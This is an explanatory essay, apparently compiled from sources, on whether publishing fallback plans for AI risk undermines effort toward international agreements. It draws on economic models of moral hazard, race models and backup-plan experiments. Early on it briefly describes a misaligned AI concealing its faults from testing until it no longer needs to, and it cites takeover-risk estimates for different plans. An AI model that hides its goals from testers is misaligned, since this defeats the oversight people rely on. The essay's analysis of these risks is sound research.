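# Should fallback plans for AI risk be made public? Moral hazard, signalling and the case for openness

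## What are fallback plans for AI risk, and why might publishing one do harm?

A fallback plan for AI risk is what someone would do, or advise others to do, if their preferred plan fails or nobody adopts it. For many people who worry about advanced AI, the preferred plan is an international agreement to slow its development. Their fallback (also called "plan B") is for a world without such an agreement, where a single government, a single company or a few employees inside a company have to manage as best they can. Since 2025, some of these people have published both plans together. An obvious worry is that readers who see the fallback will work less hard for the preferred plan.

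### The danger, and why people hold several plans

"AI risk" here means civilisation-scale harm, chiefly from superintelligence, or AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose non-profit, the AI Futures Project, writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, ranked five dangers in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview from July 2026. He worries least about misuse by terrorists, criminals and small states, except with bioweapons. He worries more about the loss of nearly all jobs, which would deprive ordinary people of political influence as well as wages, then about war between the great powers, then about power being concentrated in one to three companies, and most about loss of control. An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its makers meant to give it. If a misaligned system understood its own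 situation, it could hide the fault until it no longer needed to, so testing might never find it. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present conditions, in which companies are racing, meaning they develop AI faster than they think safe because a rival might get there first.

Many informed people reject the premise that AI poses this danger. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found one detailed scenario about superintelligence so implausible that he did not know where to begin. Readers who agree with Lee will see little point in either the main plans or the fallbacks. The dispute over publishing fallbacks is mostly among people who accept the danger but disagree about tactics.

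Those people hold several plans partly because they do not expect to get the one they want. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, depends on a deal between the United States and China to slow down. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of that deal, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Even with the deal, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

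Single plans are also fragile. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* uses the example of Google's April 2025 safety plan, which the essay rates as the best from any of the leading AI companies, and counts eight conditions that must all hold for it to work. If each of eight independent conditions has a 90% chance of holding, all eight hold only 43% of the time. The essay prefers conditions joined by "or", where one success makes up for another failure. A fallback plan provides such an alternative to the whole main plan. If it would rescue 30% of the cases in which the main plan fails, the overall chance of success rises from 43% to 60%. This calculation assumes that adding the fallback doesn't change the main plan's 43% chance of success, which critics of publication doubt.

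### Greenblatt's ladder

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) is the fullest short example of a main plan with its fallbacks. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, sorted the plans by the political will each one needs, meaning how much cost and delay governments and companies will accept to reduce the risk. Less political will leaves less time for safety work.

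Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of slow, controlled AI development. In Plan B there is no such cooperation, but the US government secures a lead of one to three years over competitors, and developers use that time for safety. A developer that is a year ahead, for example, can slow down for most of a year without being overtaken. Plan C depends on one company that has a lead of two to nine months and is willing to use it up for safety. In Plan D the company has little interest in safety, but a small team inside it, perhaps ten people, does what it can with a limited share of the computing power. Plan E covers the case in which almost nobody is making an effort, and Greenblatt's advice for it is to work on raising political will.

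Greenblatt estimated takeover risk, the chance that AI systems seize control from people, at about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These are one forecaster's judgements, as nobody has measured such risks. He has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19% and left Plan D near 45%. The plans still rank in the order one would expect, and Plan A is much the safest under either set of estimates.

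Yet Greenblatt's practical advice was to put most effort into Plans C and D, and to look above all to the staff and leaders of AI companies. On the original figures, moving from Plan E to Plan D lowers the risk by 30 percentage points and takes a few committed people and some computing power. Moving from D all the way to A lowers it by another 38 points, but takes a treaty between rivals. Someone deciding where to spend the next year has to weigh the size of each gain against the odds of bringing it about, and a modest improvement in a likely scenario can be worth more than a large one in an unlikely scenario. Even so, when *AI 2040* came out, Greenblatt said that its Plan A was unlikely to happen but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile.

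A fallback plan can name a trigger, a stated event or finding that puts it into effect, such as the collapse of a negotiation. Greenblatt's rungs instead describe how much political will there turns out to be, and people find out roughly which rung they are on by looking around. This treats political will, for the purpose of choosing a plan, as something the plans themselves hardly affect. But political will consists of what officials, executives and voters believe and want, and some of them read plans or read about them. If advice about Plans C and D changes what they believe about Plan A, then publishing the ladder changes which rung people are on.

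*AI 2040* reuses these letters for somewhat different plans. Its Plan B is far more hostile, and it adds a Plan S, for a shutdown. Below, "Greenblatt's ladder" refers to the October 2025 version.

### Whose fallback?

The same plan can be either a first choice or a fallback. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a president could lead with any of the plans in *AI 2040* that involve competing with China, or could try to negotiate first and turn to one of them if the talks failed. The steps might be much the same in both cases, but in the second the president would have preferred a deal, and outsiders cannot see that preference directly.

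People who agree about the danger also rank the plans differently. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours a shutdown, meaning a lasting ban on frontier AI development. For him, a controlled slowdown, which is Kokotajlo's main plan, is second-best. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, Soares doubts that the slowdown would work as written, but sees some chance that attempting it would produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down.

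A simpler division was already in use by October 2025. The physicist Max Tegmark had asked people in AI safety whether they were in the camp that would race to superintelligence safely or the camp that would not race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply published that month, objected that the question turned a division of labour into a quarrel. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence later, when people can do it safely. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. Someone can work on Plan 2 and still want Plan 1 to succeed.

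The post then makes two observations that complicate this friendly picture. First, it claims that Plan 2 gets so much more money than Plan 1 that an extra contribution to Plan 1 may do more good, even by the judgment of someone with more faith in Plan 2. It gives no figures for this. Second, it says many people who work on Plan 2 are reluctant to say publicly that Plan 1 would be good, for instance by signing a statement against building superintelligence. The post partly blames the influence of colleagues. It says people who sincerely want to make the best of a bad situation often work beside others who want their own side to win and have found reasons why it should, and that the second group's reluctance spreads to the first. This is a guess about motives, and it is hard to test from outside.

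Readers criticised the post from both sides. One argued that how people divide their effort should depend more on how neglected each possibility is than on how confident they are in it, because every serious possibility deserves some preparation. On this view, a person who expects a race to end in disaster should still want somebody working on safety within it, if nobody else is. Another reader thought the two plans were less compatible than the post allowed, arguing that someone who has stopped trying to halt the race has a reason to run faster, so that the more careful team gets there first.

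### Four acts

Arguments about fallbacks tend to run together four things a person might do.

*Having* a fallback means only having thought about what to do if the preferred plan fails. For example, an engineer who hopes for a treaty may also have considered what their company should do if none comes. *Preparing* a fallback takes money and people, because somebody has to build the tools, train the staff and secure the computing power in advance. Kokotajlo compares this work to planning for a war, which he says never goes according to plan but is never won without a great deal of planning. *Publishing* a fallback lets anyone read it. *Campaigning* for it means asking somebody with power to adopt it.

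Preparing a fallback plan, publishing it and campaigning for it can happen separately. A government can prepare for years and publish nothing, and a researcher can publish a plan that nobody has begun to prepare. Someone can also campaign for a fallback without admitting that it is one, and the audience will then assume it is the campaigner's first choice. Greenblatt's post published a plan and gave colleagues some advice about where to work. That advice is partway to campaigning, though its natural readers work in AI companies, not legislatures. A company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers call for which safeguards, is harder to classify because it may both announce a fallback and commit the company to it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does this where it makes safeguards depend on what rivals do.

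Thinking about a fallback plan, preparing it and publishing it are separate acts, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. Someone who fears that plan B will draw money and talent away from the main plan is objecting to preparing it, and keeping it secret would not address that objection. The fear of what a foreign intelligence service might learn is an objection to publishing the plan, but not to an engineer thinking about it privately.

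### Five audiences

A published plan has at least five audiences. Allies share the author's main plan, and include the funders, researchers and campaigners who might carry it out. They read partly to decide where to put their own time and money. Governments want to know what is feasible and what experts expect. Most of the public will never open the document. Mowshowitz remarks that most people who come across a long plan reduce it to a few key sentences, which the author does not get to choose. Rival companies can compare the plan with their own and ask what it would let them do. Rival states can search it for intentions and weak points.

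An author may have only one of these audiences in mind. A post on a specialist forum is usually meant for a few hundred colleagues, who know the background and can tell planning for an outcome from wanting it. But officials in Washington and Beijing can read it too. The details that make the post useful to colleagues, such as lead times, probabilities and advice on what to do first, also make it useful to other readers.

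### What people hope for and what they fear

There are four arguments for publishing fallback plans. First, a plan that is already public will be available in a crisis. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change comes only in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. Second, outside critics can find mistakes the authors missed or come up with something better. Third, people in other organisations can start on the parts that nobody has begun. Fourth, stating the second choice as openly as the first gives others a fair chance to judge both.

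Against this stand four alleged costs, and two of them need a term from economics.

One possible harm is that allies put less effort into the main plan because they feel protected if it fails. People often call this moral hazard. Strictly, moral hazard means taking less care because someone or something else will absorb part of the loss, as when a cyclist with theft insurance doesn't bother with a second lock. Risk compensation means taking less care because one feels better protected, whoever bears the loss. A cyclist who rides faster because of a new helmet is still the one who gets hurt in a crash. Both can occur with AI, in different people. A campaigner who eases off because a fallback plan exists is showing risk compensation, since they would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. A company that takes a gamble whose losses would fall mostly on the rest of the world is closer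 to moral hazard.

Another alleged harm is that publishing a fallback plan signals to governments that the main plan is lost. A signal is an act from which an audience infers something it cannot observe, such as what the author believes. A manager who finds an employee's freshly updated CV on the office printer will probably conclude that the employee is thinking of leaving, although some people update their CVs every January out of habit. Similarly, an official who reads a careful plan for a world without a treaty may conclude that the experts no longer expect a treaty, and see little reason to spend political capital on one.

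Critics also fear that a plan for racing carefully, signed by cautious people, would make racing respectable, because a company could cite it to justify racing. And they fear that rivals could learn useful details from a plan, such as how long the side that published it would hold back or which safeguards it would give up first.

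## In theory, when does a fallback weaken effort on the main plan?

### What carries over from insurance

Economists worked out the logic of moral hazard by thinking about health insurance. In 1963 Kenneth Arrow asked why so many medical costs went uninsured, and argued that the government should fill the gaps. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that full cover may be a bad idea, because people who pay nothing for each visit to the doctor will go more often. He called this a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", as quoted in *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Arrow accepted Pauly's point in the same issue of the journal.

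Pauly's patients may well know that their extra visits push up premiums. *The economics of moral hazard* (2010), a reprint of Pauly's reply, compares their position to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. A patient who skips an extra visit saves almost nothing, because they share the saving with all the other policyholders.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied the general case in which people share a risk and one of them can privately change the odds of a loss. For example, an insurer that could see how careful its customers were would make their cover depend on that care. Since it usually can't, it leaves them to pay part of each loss and looks for indirect evidence of care. Holmstrom worked out when such imperfect evidence improves the contract.

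Unlike insurance, a published fallback plan involves no contract. Campaigners for the main plan pay no premium, and no insurer can cut the cover of those who slack, so the usual remedies are missing. The incentive to slack remains, because work on the main plan takes time and money and achieves less if failure would do less damage. Pauly's dilemma also remains, because a treaty on AI would protect people whether or not they had campaigned for it. Each campaigner therefore carries the whole burden of their own work but gets a tiny share of the benefit.

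Fire insurance moves a loss from the homeowner to the insurer, whereas a fallback that works makes the loss smaller, as a sprinkler system does. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, revives an objection by the economist Harold Demsetz, who thought moral hazard was a cost like any other. Demsetz advised comparing policies given how people really behave, instead of measuring them against a world in which nobody slacks. For fallback plans, this means asking whether the harm a fallback prevents outweighs the effort lost on the main plan.

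### A worked model

Suppose a coalition is campaigning for a treaty and has to decide how hard to work. Let e be its effort, measured by the chance of success that the effort buys, so that e = 0.8 means an 80% chance that the main plan succeeds. Each extra point costs more than the last, because the easiest supporters sign up first. The total cost of effort is k·e²/2, where a higher k means that success is more expensive. If the main plan fails, the coalition suffers a loss L. A fallback removes a share b of that loss and leaves (1 − b)L. The coalition chooses e to make this sum as small as possible:

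k·e²/2 + (1 − e)(1 − b)L

The first term is the cost of the work and the second is the expected loss. A small increase in effort raises the cost at the rate k·e and lowers the expected loss at the rate (1 − b)L. The coalition stops adding effort when the two rates are equal, which gives e = (1 − b)L/k. A better fallback, meaning a higher b, therefore reduces effort. With L = 100 and k = 125, the results are as follows.

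| Share of loss removed (b) | Effort (e) | Expected loss | Cost of effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 30 | 22.5 | 52.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 20 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

A fallback that removes a quarter of the loss raises the expected loss from 20 to 30, because failure is milder but twice as likely. With these numbers, the worst fallback removes 37.5% of the loss and raises the expected loss to 31.25. Only a fallback that removes more than 75% brings the expected loss below 20. With a weaker one, people relax enough that the added risk of failure outweighs the smaller loss.

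The total cost, however, falls with each row of the table. A coalition that bears the whole loss itself is always better off with a fallback. When b = 0.25, it could keep its effort at 0.8 and bring the total down to 55, because failures would be milder. It reduces its effort only because that lowers the total further, to 52.5.

A fallback can do more harm than good when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose strangers also stand to lose 100 if the main plan fails, and the fallback protects them in the same proportion. With b = 0.25, the coalition gains 7.5 but the strangers' expected loss rises from 20 to 30, so the two groups together are worse off by 2.5. If the strangers stand to lose 10,000, their expected loss rises by 1,000 and the coalition still gains only 7.5. Advanced AI is much closer to the second case, since any one campaigner or company would bear a tiny share of a worldwide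 catastrophe.

Whether a fallback does harm also depends on the main plan's original chance of success, e₀. In this model, a fallback raises the expected loss only if b is below 2 − 1/e₀. When e₀ is 0.8, this limit is the 75% in the table. When e₀ is 0.5 or less, the limit is zero or negative, so every fallback lowers the expected loss despite the lost effort.

The AI Futures Project estimates a 5 to 20% chance of a deal between the United States and China, far below one half. In Greenblatt's original figures, falling from Plan A to Plan E, where almost nobody makes an effort, adds 68 percentage points of takeover risk. Plan D removes 30 of those points, which gives a rough value for b of 44%. In the model, a fallback of that quality would do net harm only if the treaty's chance without it were above about 64%.

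One version of this result doesn't depend on the shape of the cost curve. At worst, a fallback reduces the main plan's chance of success to zero, which leaves an expected loss of (1 − b)L. That is less than the original (1 − e₀)L whenever b is greater than e₀. So someone who gives the treaty a 20% chance and believes that Plan D removes 44% of the loss should want Plan D to exist even if it ended the campaign for the treaty. If they thought Plan D removed only 5%, this argument wouldn't guarantee that having it reduces the expected loss.

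The warning about middling fallbacks is less robust. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988) showed that, even in a very simple model of insurance, effort can jump as the terms of a policy change, and need not move in one direction. Effort can jump this way in an all-or-nothing campaign. Suppose a campaign costs 40 and gives an 80% chance of success, and anything smaller achieves nothing. The campaign is worth running as long as 80(1 − b) is more than 40, so b must be below 0.5. If a fallback removes 49% of the loss, the campaign still goes ahead and the expected loss falls from 20 to about 10. If it removes 51%, the campaign is no longer worth running and the expected loss rises to 49. Campaigns that need a critical mass of support may be closer to this example than to the smooth curve.

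### Real quality and believed quality

The coalition in the model knows exactly how good its fallback is. Real people often don't, and publication first affects what they believe. They choose their effort based on what they believe b to be, but their loss depends on the true b. Suppose the true b is 0.25, so the loss from failure is 75 regardless of what anyone believes.

| What people believe | Effort (e) | Expected loss | Cost of effort | Total cost |
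|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no fallback (b = 0) | 0.8 | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| The truth (b = 0.25) | 0.6 | 30 | 22.5 | 52.5 |
| The fallback is very good (b = 0.75) | 0.2 | 60 | 2.5 | 62.5 |

If people thought there was no fallback, an accurate publication doubles the expected loss, from 15 to 30. If they had assumed that someone had an excellent plan, the same publication halves it, from 60 to 30. Committed campaigners may be nearer the first group, and members of the public who trust the companies to manage the risk may be nearer the second, so the same document can do harm among its author's allies while doing good among everyone else.

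Once effort is counted too, knowing the truth gives the lowest total. People who don't know about the fallback work harder than they would if they did, and people who overrate it work too little. This is a reason to be candid with an audience that bears the whole loss. But if strangers stand to lose as much again, the totals become 70 for ignorance, 82.5 for the truth and 122.5 for overconfidence, so ignorance is best. The argument for keeping quiet relies on getting people to work harder than they would if they were fully informed, for the sake of others. That is a strange way to treat allies, though some people will accept it when the others are most of humanity.

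Readers may also overestimate how much of the problem a fallback solves. If someone who had never heard of a fallback skims a long, confident plan and decides that the problem is mostly solved, they move from the top row of the table to the bottom one, and the expected loss rises from 15 to 60. Stating probabilities, as Greenblatt did, makes this mistake harder.

Some fallbacks also work only if people read them. Plan D is partly advice to a few employees of AI companies, and if it never reaches them, it removes none of the loss. The calculations in the table are based on the assumption that the fallback would work equally well unpublished. That is reasonable for a government's emergency powers, but not for a plan that depends on strangers to carry it out.

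### When the two plans help each other

Preparing a fallback can make the main plan easier to carry out. Inspectors who can tell what a data centre is running would help enforce a treaty, and would also help a government without one supervise its own companies. In the model, preparations that serve both plans lower k. If b is 0.25 and k falls by a fifth, from 125 to 100, effort is 0.75 and the expected loss is 18.75, which is less than the 20 the coalition faced with no fallback.

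Not every shared resource works like this. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examined how safety changes when AI developers can buy inputs such as computing power more cheaply. The effect depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing power. A fallback that supplies a careful company with more chips might therefore mostly speed up its development work. The paper still offers some support for backing a careful company. If one competitor is much more safety-conscious than the rest, subsidising it can improve safety more than subsidising any of the others, depending on how the competitors' risks combine.

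A fallback can also help the main plan by being visibly bad. Suppose an official believes that the engineers could cope with a race, then learns that their own best plan for one leaves a 45% chance of takeover. The official now has a better reason to want a treaty. In the second table, this is a move from the bottom row to the middle one. The effect depends on the author being frank about the plan's weaknesses, and an author who wants the plan adopted has a motive to play them down.

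### The doomed climber

A fallback might do harm even if nobody works less on the main plan. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher but would not stop her from eventually falling. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but a fall from much higher would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

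Cappelen and colleagues suggest that much AI safety work is like chalk. Their argument has four premises. First, a safety failure, which for AI they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen at some point. Second, the more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the outcome to be. Third, safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure. Fourth, nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people should not provide safety measures. The philosophers offer this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

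The argument depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain, which rules out the main benefit chalk might have, getting the climber safely to the top. Suppose a low fall does 1 unit of harm and a high fall does 10. Without chalk she is certain to have a low fall, so the harm is 1. With chalk she has a high fall with probability q, so the expected harm is 10q. If q is 1, the chalk is plainly harmful, but if q is below 10% she should have it. So when failure isn't certain, whether she should have chalk depends on how likely a high fall is and how much worse it is than a low one. Chalk may still be the worse choice. If a high fall does 1,000 units of harm, for example, the chalk has to work more than 99.9% of the time to be worth having.

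Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that safety could ever be so reliable. Every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect control gets harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. And even if AI strengthens safeguards as fast as it strengthens threats, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a single bad swing could lead to disaster. These are good reasons to expect an eventual failure if AI keeps getting more powerful for ever, but they are weaker if its progress might stop. People who hope for a pause or a shutdown see safety work in roughly this way, as worth doing because it only has to prevent disaster until then.

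The argument also works only if the low fall happens instead of the high one. If the climber recovers from a broken ankle and sets off again, withholding the chalk may only have delayed the fatal fall. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to every new climb. But AI developers who resume work after an accident keep the technology they already had, so their next climb starts from the height at which they fell. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the overall effect of safety measures is complicated if a final disaster will come whatever anyone does.

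Most fallback plans both make failure less likely and limit the damage if it happens. Cappelen and colleagues call limiting the damage mitigation, and doubt that it will be good enough. They add that mitigation can do harm by making the timing of failures more variable, even if the average stays the same. Suppose the damage is the square of AI's power at the moment of failure. A failure that is certain to come at power 5 does 25 units of damage, whereas a failure equally likely to come at power 2 or power 8 does 34 on average.

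However, they concede that some safety measures might leave the climber in less danger even if she climbs higher. Handles on the rock face, for example, would make a fall less likely and give her something to grab if she fell. A rehearsed procedure for shutting down data centres quickly would help in both ways too. Advice on how a company can stay just safe enough to keep racing is mostly like chalk, which improves her grip but wouldn't help her once she fell.

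### Developers who spend safety on speed

The climber with chalk gets higher because she chooses to keep going. Several economic models represent the same choice by AI developers. Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned one of these models into a web app, describes the "safety-performance tradeoff" developed by Robert Trager and four colleagues. In this tradeoff, companies choose how capable to make their systems, and more capable systems are riskier. After a safety breakthrough, a company can have the same performance at less risk, or better performance at the same risk. Competition pushes it towards better performance, which may cancel the whole safety benefit. A published plan for racing carefully could have this effect if it let companies develop AI at their present speed with less danger.

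A company can use safety improvements to add performance only up to a limit, after which further improvements reduce the risk. Small breakthroughs may therefore achieve nothing while large ones help. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reports a similar problem with weak rules, in a model with a regulator, the maker of a general-purpose AI system and a company that adapts it to a particular use. Weak rules for the adapting company alone can make the final product less safe, whereas stronger and better-placed rules can improve both safety and performance.

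Researchers disagree about whether better safety could raise the total risk. Modeling Cooperation says this can happen in the trade-off model only under restrictive assumptions, and calls it "highly unlikely to apply in practice". But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper on races between states by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, concludes that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or even reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

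*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism community, explains that extra safety work can lower the chance of survival even when a developer has no competitor. In a simple example along the same lines, a single developer values life without new AI at 10 and a catastrophe at 0. AI of capability C adds C to the value of survival, and the chance of survival is 1 − C/S, where S is the amount of safety work done by others. The developer maximises expected value, (10 + C)(1 − C/S), by choosing C = (S − 10)/2. If S is 20, the developer chooses a capability of 5 and the chance of survival is 75%. If S doubles to 40, the developer chooses 15 and the chance of survival falls to 62.5%. With a legal cap on capability at 5, the same extra work would have raised the chance of survival to 87.5%.

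Mistaken beliefs can make matters much worse here too. If S is 20 but the developer believes it is 40, the developer chooses a capability of 15 and the chance of survival is only 25%.

The post illustrates the reversal with heroin, which causes fewer deaths than alcohol because its dangers put most people off. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, far more people would probably use it, and it might well kill more people than it does now.

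Safety work backfires like this only if people are holding back a great deal because of the danger. A reader of the post doubted that AI companies were, arguing that they showed little "meaningful restraint" and that a company already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response to better safety. The author largely agreed about the present, but thought there was a good chance that companies would show more restraint as AI systems became more powerful and more dangerous. If so, a fallback is least likely to encourage extra risk-taking while companies are going as fast as they can, and most likely to do so once a slowdown has begun to work, because only then can they speed up.

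The risk of disaster can also keep rivals cooperating. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a technology. A firm continues whatever its rival does if the risk is low compared with the profits, but if the risk is high, it prefers to stop as long as its rival does too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let the firms speed up and slow down freely while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

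Some sample values show how a fallback could affect such a pair. Suppose that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, that its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and that the hazard rate is the same at any distance ahead of safety. If the hazard rate is above 1, the firms can sustain a safe pace, and all-out racing is not an equilibrium because at least one firm would do better by changing course. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms can sustain either a safe pace or all-out racing. Below 0.5, they cannot sustain a safe pace. A fallback that rescued the firms from a quarter of all disasters would cut a hazard rate of 1.2 to 0.9, and all-out racing would become an equilibrium. If it rescued them from two-thirds, the rate would fall to 0.4 and the firms could no longer sustain a safe pace.

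Faster safety research has the opposite effect in this model. If safety advanced at 90% of the firms' top speed, the two thresholds would drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and even a hazard of 0.4 would rule out all-out racing. A firm that stays level with safety could then grow almost as fast as one that races, so it would give up little by waiting. A fallback that speeds up safety research and one that promises to clean up after an accident could therefore have opposite effects on the same two firms.

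## What do experiments on backup plans and geoengineering show?

In economic models, people with a fallback make less effort because failure would harm them less. Real people may not make that calculation, or may find the fallback so alarming that they work harder. The closest evidence comes from psychology experiments on backup plans and from climate policy, where people have argued since the 1990s about whether discussing other remedies weakens support for cutting emissions.

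### Backup plans in the laboratory

In *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, Shin and Milkman (2016) asked people to unscramble sentences and promised a small prize to those who did well. Before starting, some participants had to think about what they would do if they missed the prize. When the prize was an energy bar, for instance, they thought of other ways to find free food on campus. Planning took no time away from the task, but these participants unscrambled fewer sentences than people who had made no backup plan. Three further experiments had the same result.

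| Prize | Participants | Sentences solved without a backup plan | Sentences solved with one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An energy bar | 160 | 4.48 | 4.21 | −6% |
| Skipping a five-minute task | 119 | 7.23 | 6.67 | −8% |
| Skipping a five-minute task (repeat) | 368 | 7.14 | 6.80 | −5% |
| One dollar | 134 | 3.32 | 2.38 | −28% |

Shin and Milkman think that a backup plan makes failure less painful to imagine, so people want success less. In the one-dollar experiment, participants with a backup plan said they wanted the dollar less, and this weaker desire accounted for part of the gap. They were no more distracted than participants without a backup plan. Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the results either, because people who brainstormed about something else before the task did about as well as people who went straight to it.

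The true effect may be smaller than the table suggests. Shin and Milkman compared people with and without backup plans six times, and five of the six p-values fall between 0.01 and 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if backup plans made no difference, and psychologists usually treat anything below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. A real effect, tested on large enough samples, tends to produce some much lower values too. The experiments also took about ten minutes and had almost nothing at stake. Shin and Milkman suspect that the effect would be stronger for long and difficult goals, but their only evidence from outside the laboratory is a survey of 120 people at a train station. People who had a backup plan for a goal reported putting less effort into that goal, but they may have made the plan because they already cared less about it.

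The most useful result for the question of publication is in a footnote to Shin and Milkman's paper. In one of the experiments with the five-minute task, a third group made no backup plan but read about easy ways to save five minutes. They solved 7.18 sentences, almost as many as people who had read nothing. Thinking up a backup plan may therefore reduce motivation in a way that reading somebody else's does not. Each group had only a few dozen people, so this is only a hint. If it is right, though, the people most at risk of losing motivation are those who draft fallback plans, whether or not they publish them. Scientific American's *Having a "Plan B" Can Hurt Your Chances of Success* suggested that organisations give the job of making backup plans to someone who isn't pursuing the main goal, and perhaps not mention it to those who are.

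The harm also seems to depend on what the backup plan is for. In another study, Shin and Milkman found that people became more committed to a goal when they had a second way of reaching it, but wanted it less when they had planned what to settle for instead. A campaigner who lobbies both Congress and the White House has two routes to the same treaty. Greenblatt's Plan C, in which one company uses up its lead to work on safety, is for a world without a treaty, so it is the kind of plan that reduced desire in the experiments.

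### Switching too early

Backup plans can also do harm by tempting people to use them too soon. In *On the Use and Usefulness of Backup Plans* (2016), the psychologists Christopher Napolitano and Alexandra Freund proposed that a backup plan sometimes acts as a safety net and sometimes wastes resources and makes people less persistent. They tested this idea in *First Evidence for "The Backup Plan Paradox"*, mostly with a simulated negotiation. Participants read information to prepare their case, then chose a statement to make in each of seven rounds.

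In one version, with 247 participants, people could read only seven pieces of information, so every piece they read for a backup plan left one fewer for the main plan. Those who prepared a backup chose 3.92 correct statements on average, against 4.82 for those who prepared only a main plan. In the other version, 248 people could read as much as they liked, and the gap was about half as large, at 4.21 against 4.67. Preparing a backup may therefore do harm partly by taking effort away from the main plan, which matters in a field as short of researchers as AI safety. But participants in both versions decided for themselves whether to prepare a backup, and the less able negotiators may have been more likely to prepare one.

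In the next version, Napolitano and Freund randomly assigned 204 people to have a backup plan or not. The group with a backup scored 4.42 and the group without one scored 4.66, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Within the backup group, the 58% who changed plans at least once scored only 3.93, while those who stuck to the main plan scored 5.10. People changed plans more often if they thought highly of their backup, even after the researchers adjusted for how well they had done in the previous round. Comparing switchers with non-switchers gives weaker evidence than comparing the two groups, because participants were not randomly assigned to switch.

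A government could make the same mistake with AI. If it had a well-developed plan for managing without a treaty, it might walk out of the talks at the first serious setback, even though its negotiators had worked as hard as ever until then. Agreeing on a trigger in advance would help, because it would set how badly the talks must go before anyone turns to the fallback.

### A second chance at the exam

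Students who can resit an exam have an unusually dependable fallback. In *Do Resit Exams Promote Lower Investments of Study Time*, Nijenkamp, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2016) modelled how a calculating student would respond to having one. Passing a multiple-choice exam depends partly on lucky guesses, so a student with a second chance can study less, hope to pass, and do the rest of the work only after failing. In their model, the option to resit lowers the best amount of study for the first attempt by about a fifth, although it makes the student more likely to pass in the end.

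Nijenkamp and colleagues then had students buy imaginary study time for an imaginary exam. Each unit cost one cent, and a pass earned ten. The students bought less for the first attempt when they knew they could resit, and those who did better on a test of careful reasoning cut back more. So buying less study time here was more a sensible response to the rules than a failure of character, as Pauly said of insured patients. *Controlling the Resit Effect by Means of Investment Depreciation*, a later paper on resits, compares this result with Shin and Milkman's and proposes a different explanation from theirs, which was a loss of desire.

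The effect also appears in a real classroom, but it is modest. Nijenkamp and colleagues describe an experiment by Grabe in an undergraduate psychology course. Students who had three attempts at each test, with the best one counting, averaged 31.3 out of 45 on their first attempt. Students with a single attempt averaged 33.6. When the last attempt counted instead, the first-attempt average was 32.4, which was not clearly different from the single-attempt average.

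In the experiments with imaginary exams, students cut back less if the resit was uncertain, or if they had to reach a minimum grade on the first attempt to qualify for it. It would be harder to enforce a similar condition for AI, with fallback plans available only to those who had made a serious attempt at the main plan. A university can refuse a resit to a student who didn't try, but a government is unlikely to withhold an emergency plan during an emergency because its diplomats had made little effort, and the diplomats know this.

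### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It would not remove the greenhouse gases that cause warming, so it could only partly replace emission cuts. Like a fallback plan for AI, it might limit the damage if a difficult international effort falls short, and many people have objected to discussing it for fear of weakening that effort.

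*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) summarises the legal scholar Albert Lin's version of the objection, which compares a government that researches geoengineering to an insurer and the public to its customers. A 2020 review found 33 papers that discussed this moral hazard, but few researchers had run experiments to test whether it was real.

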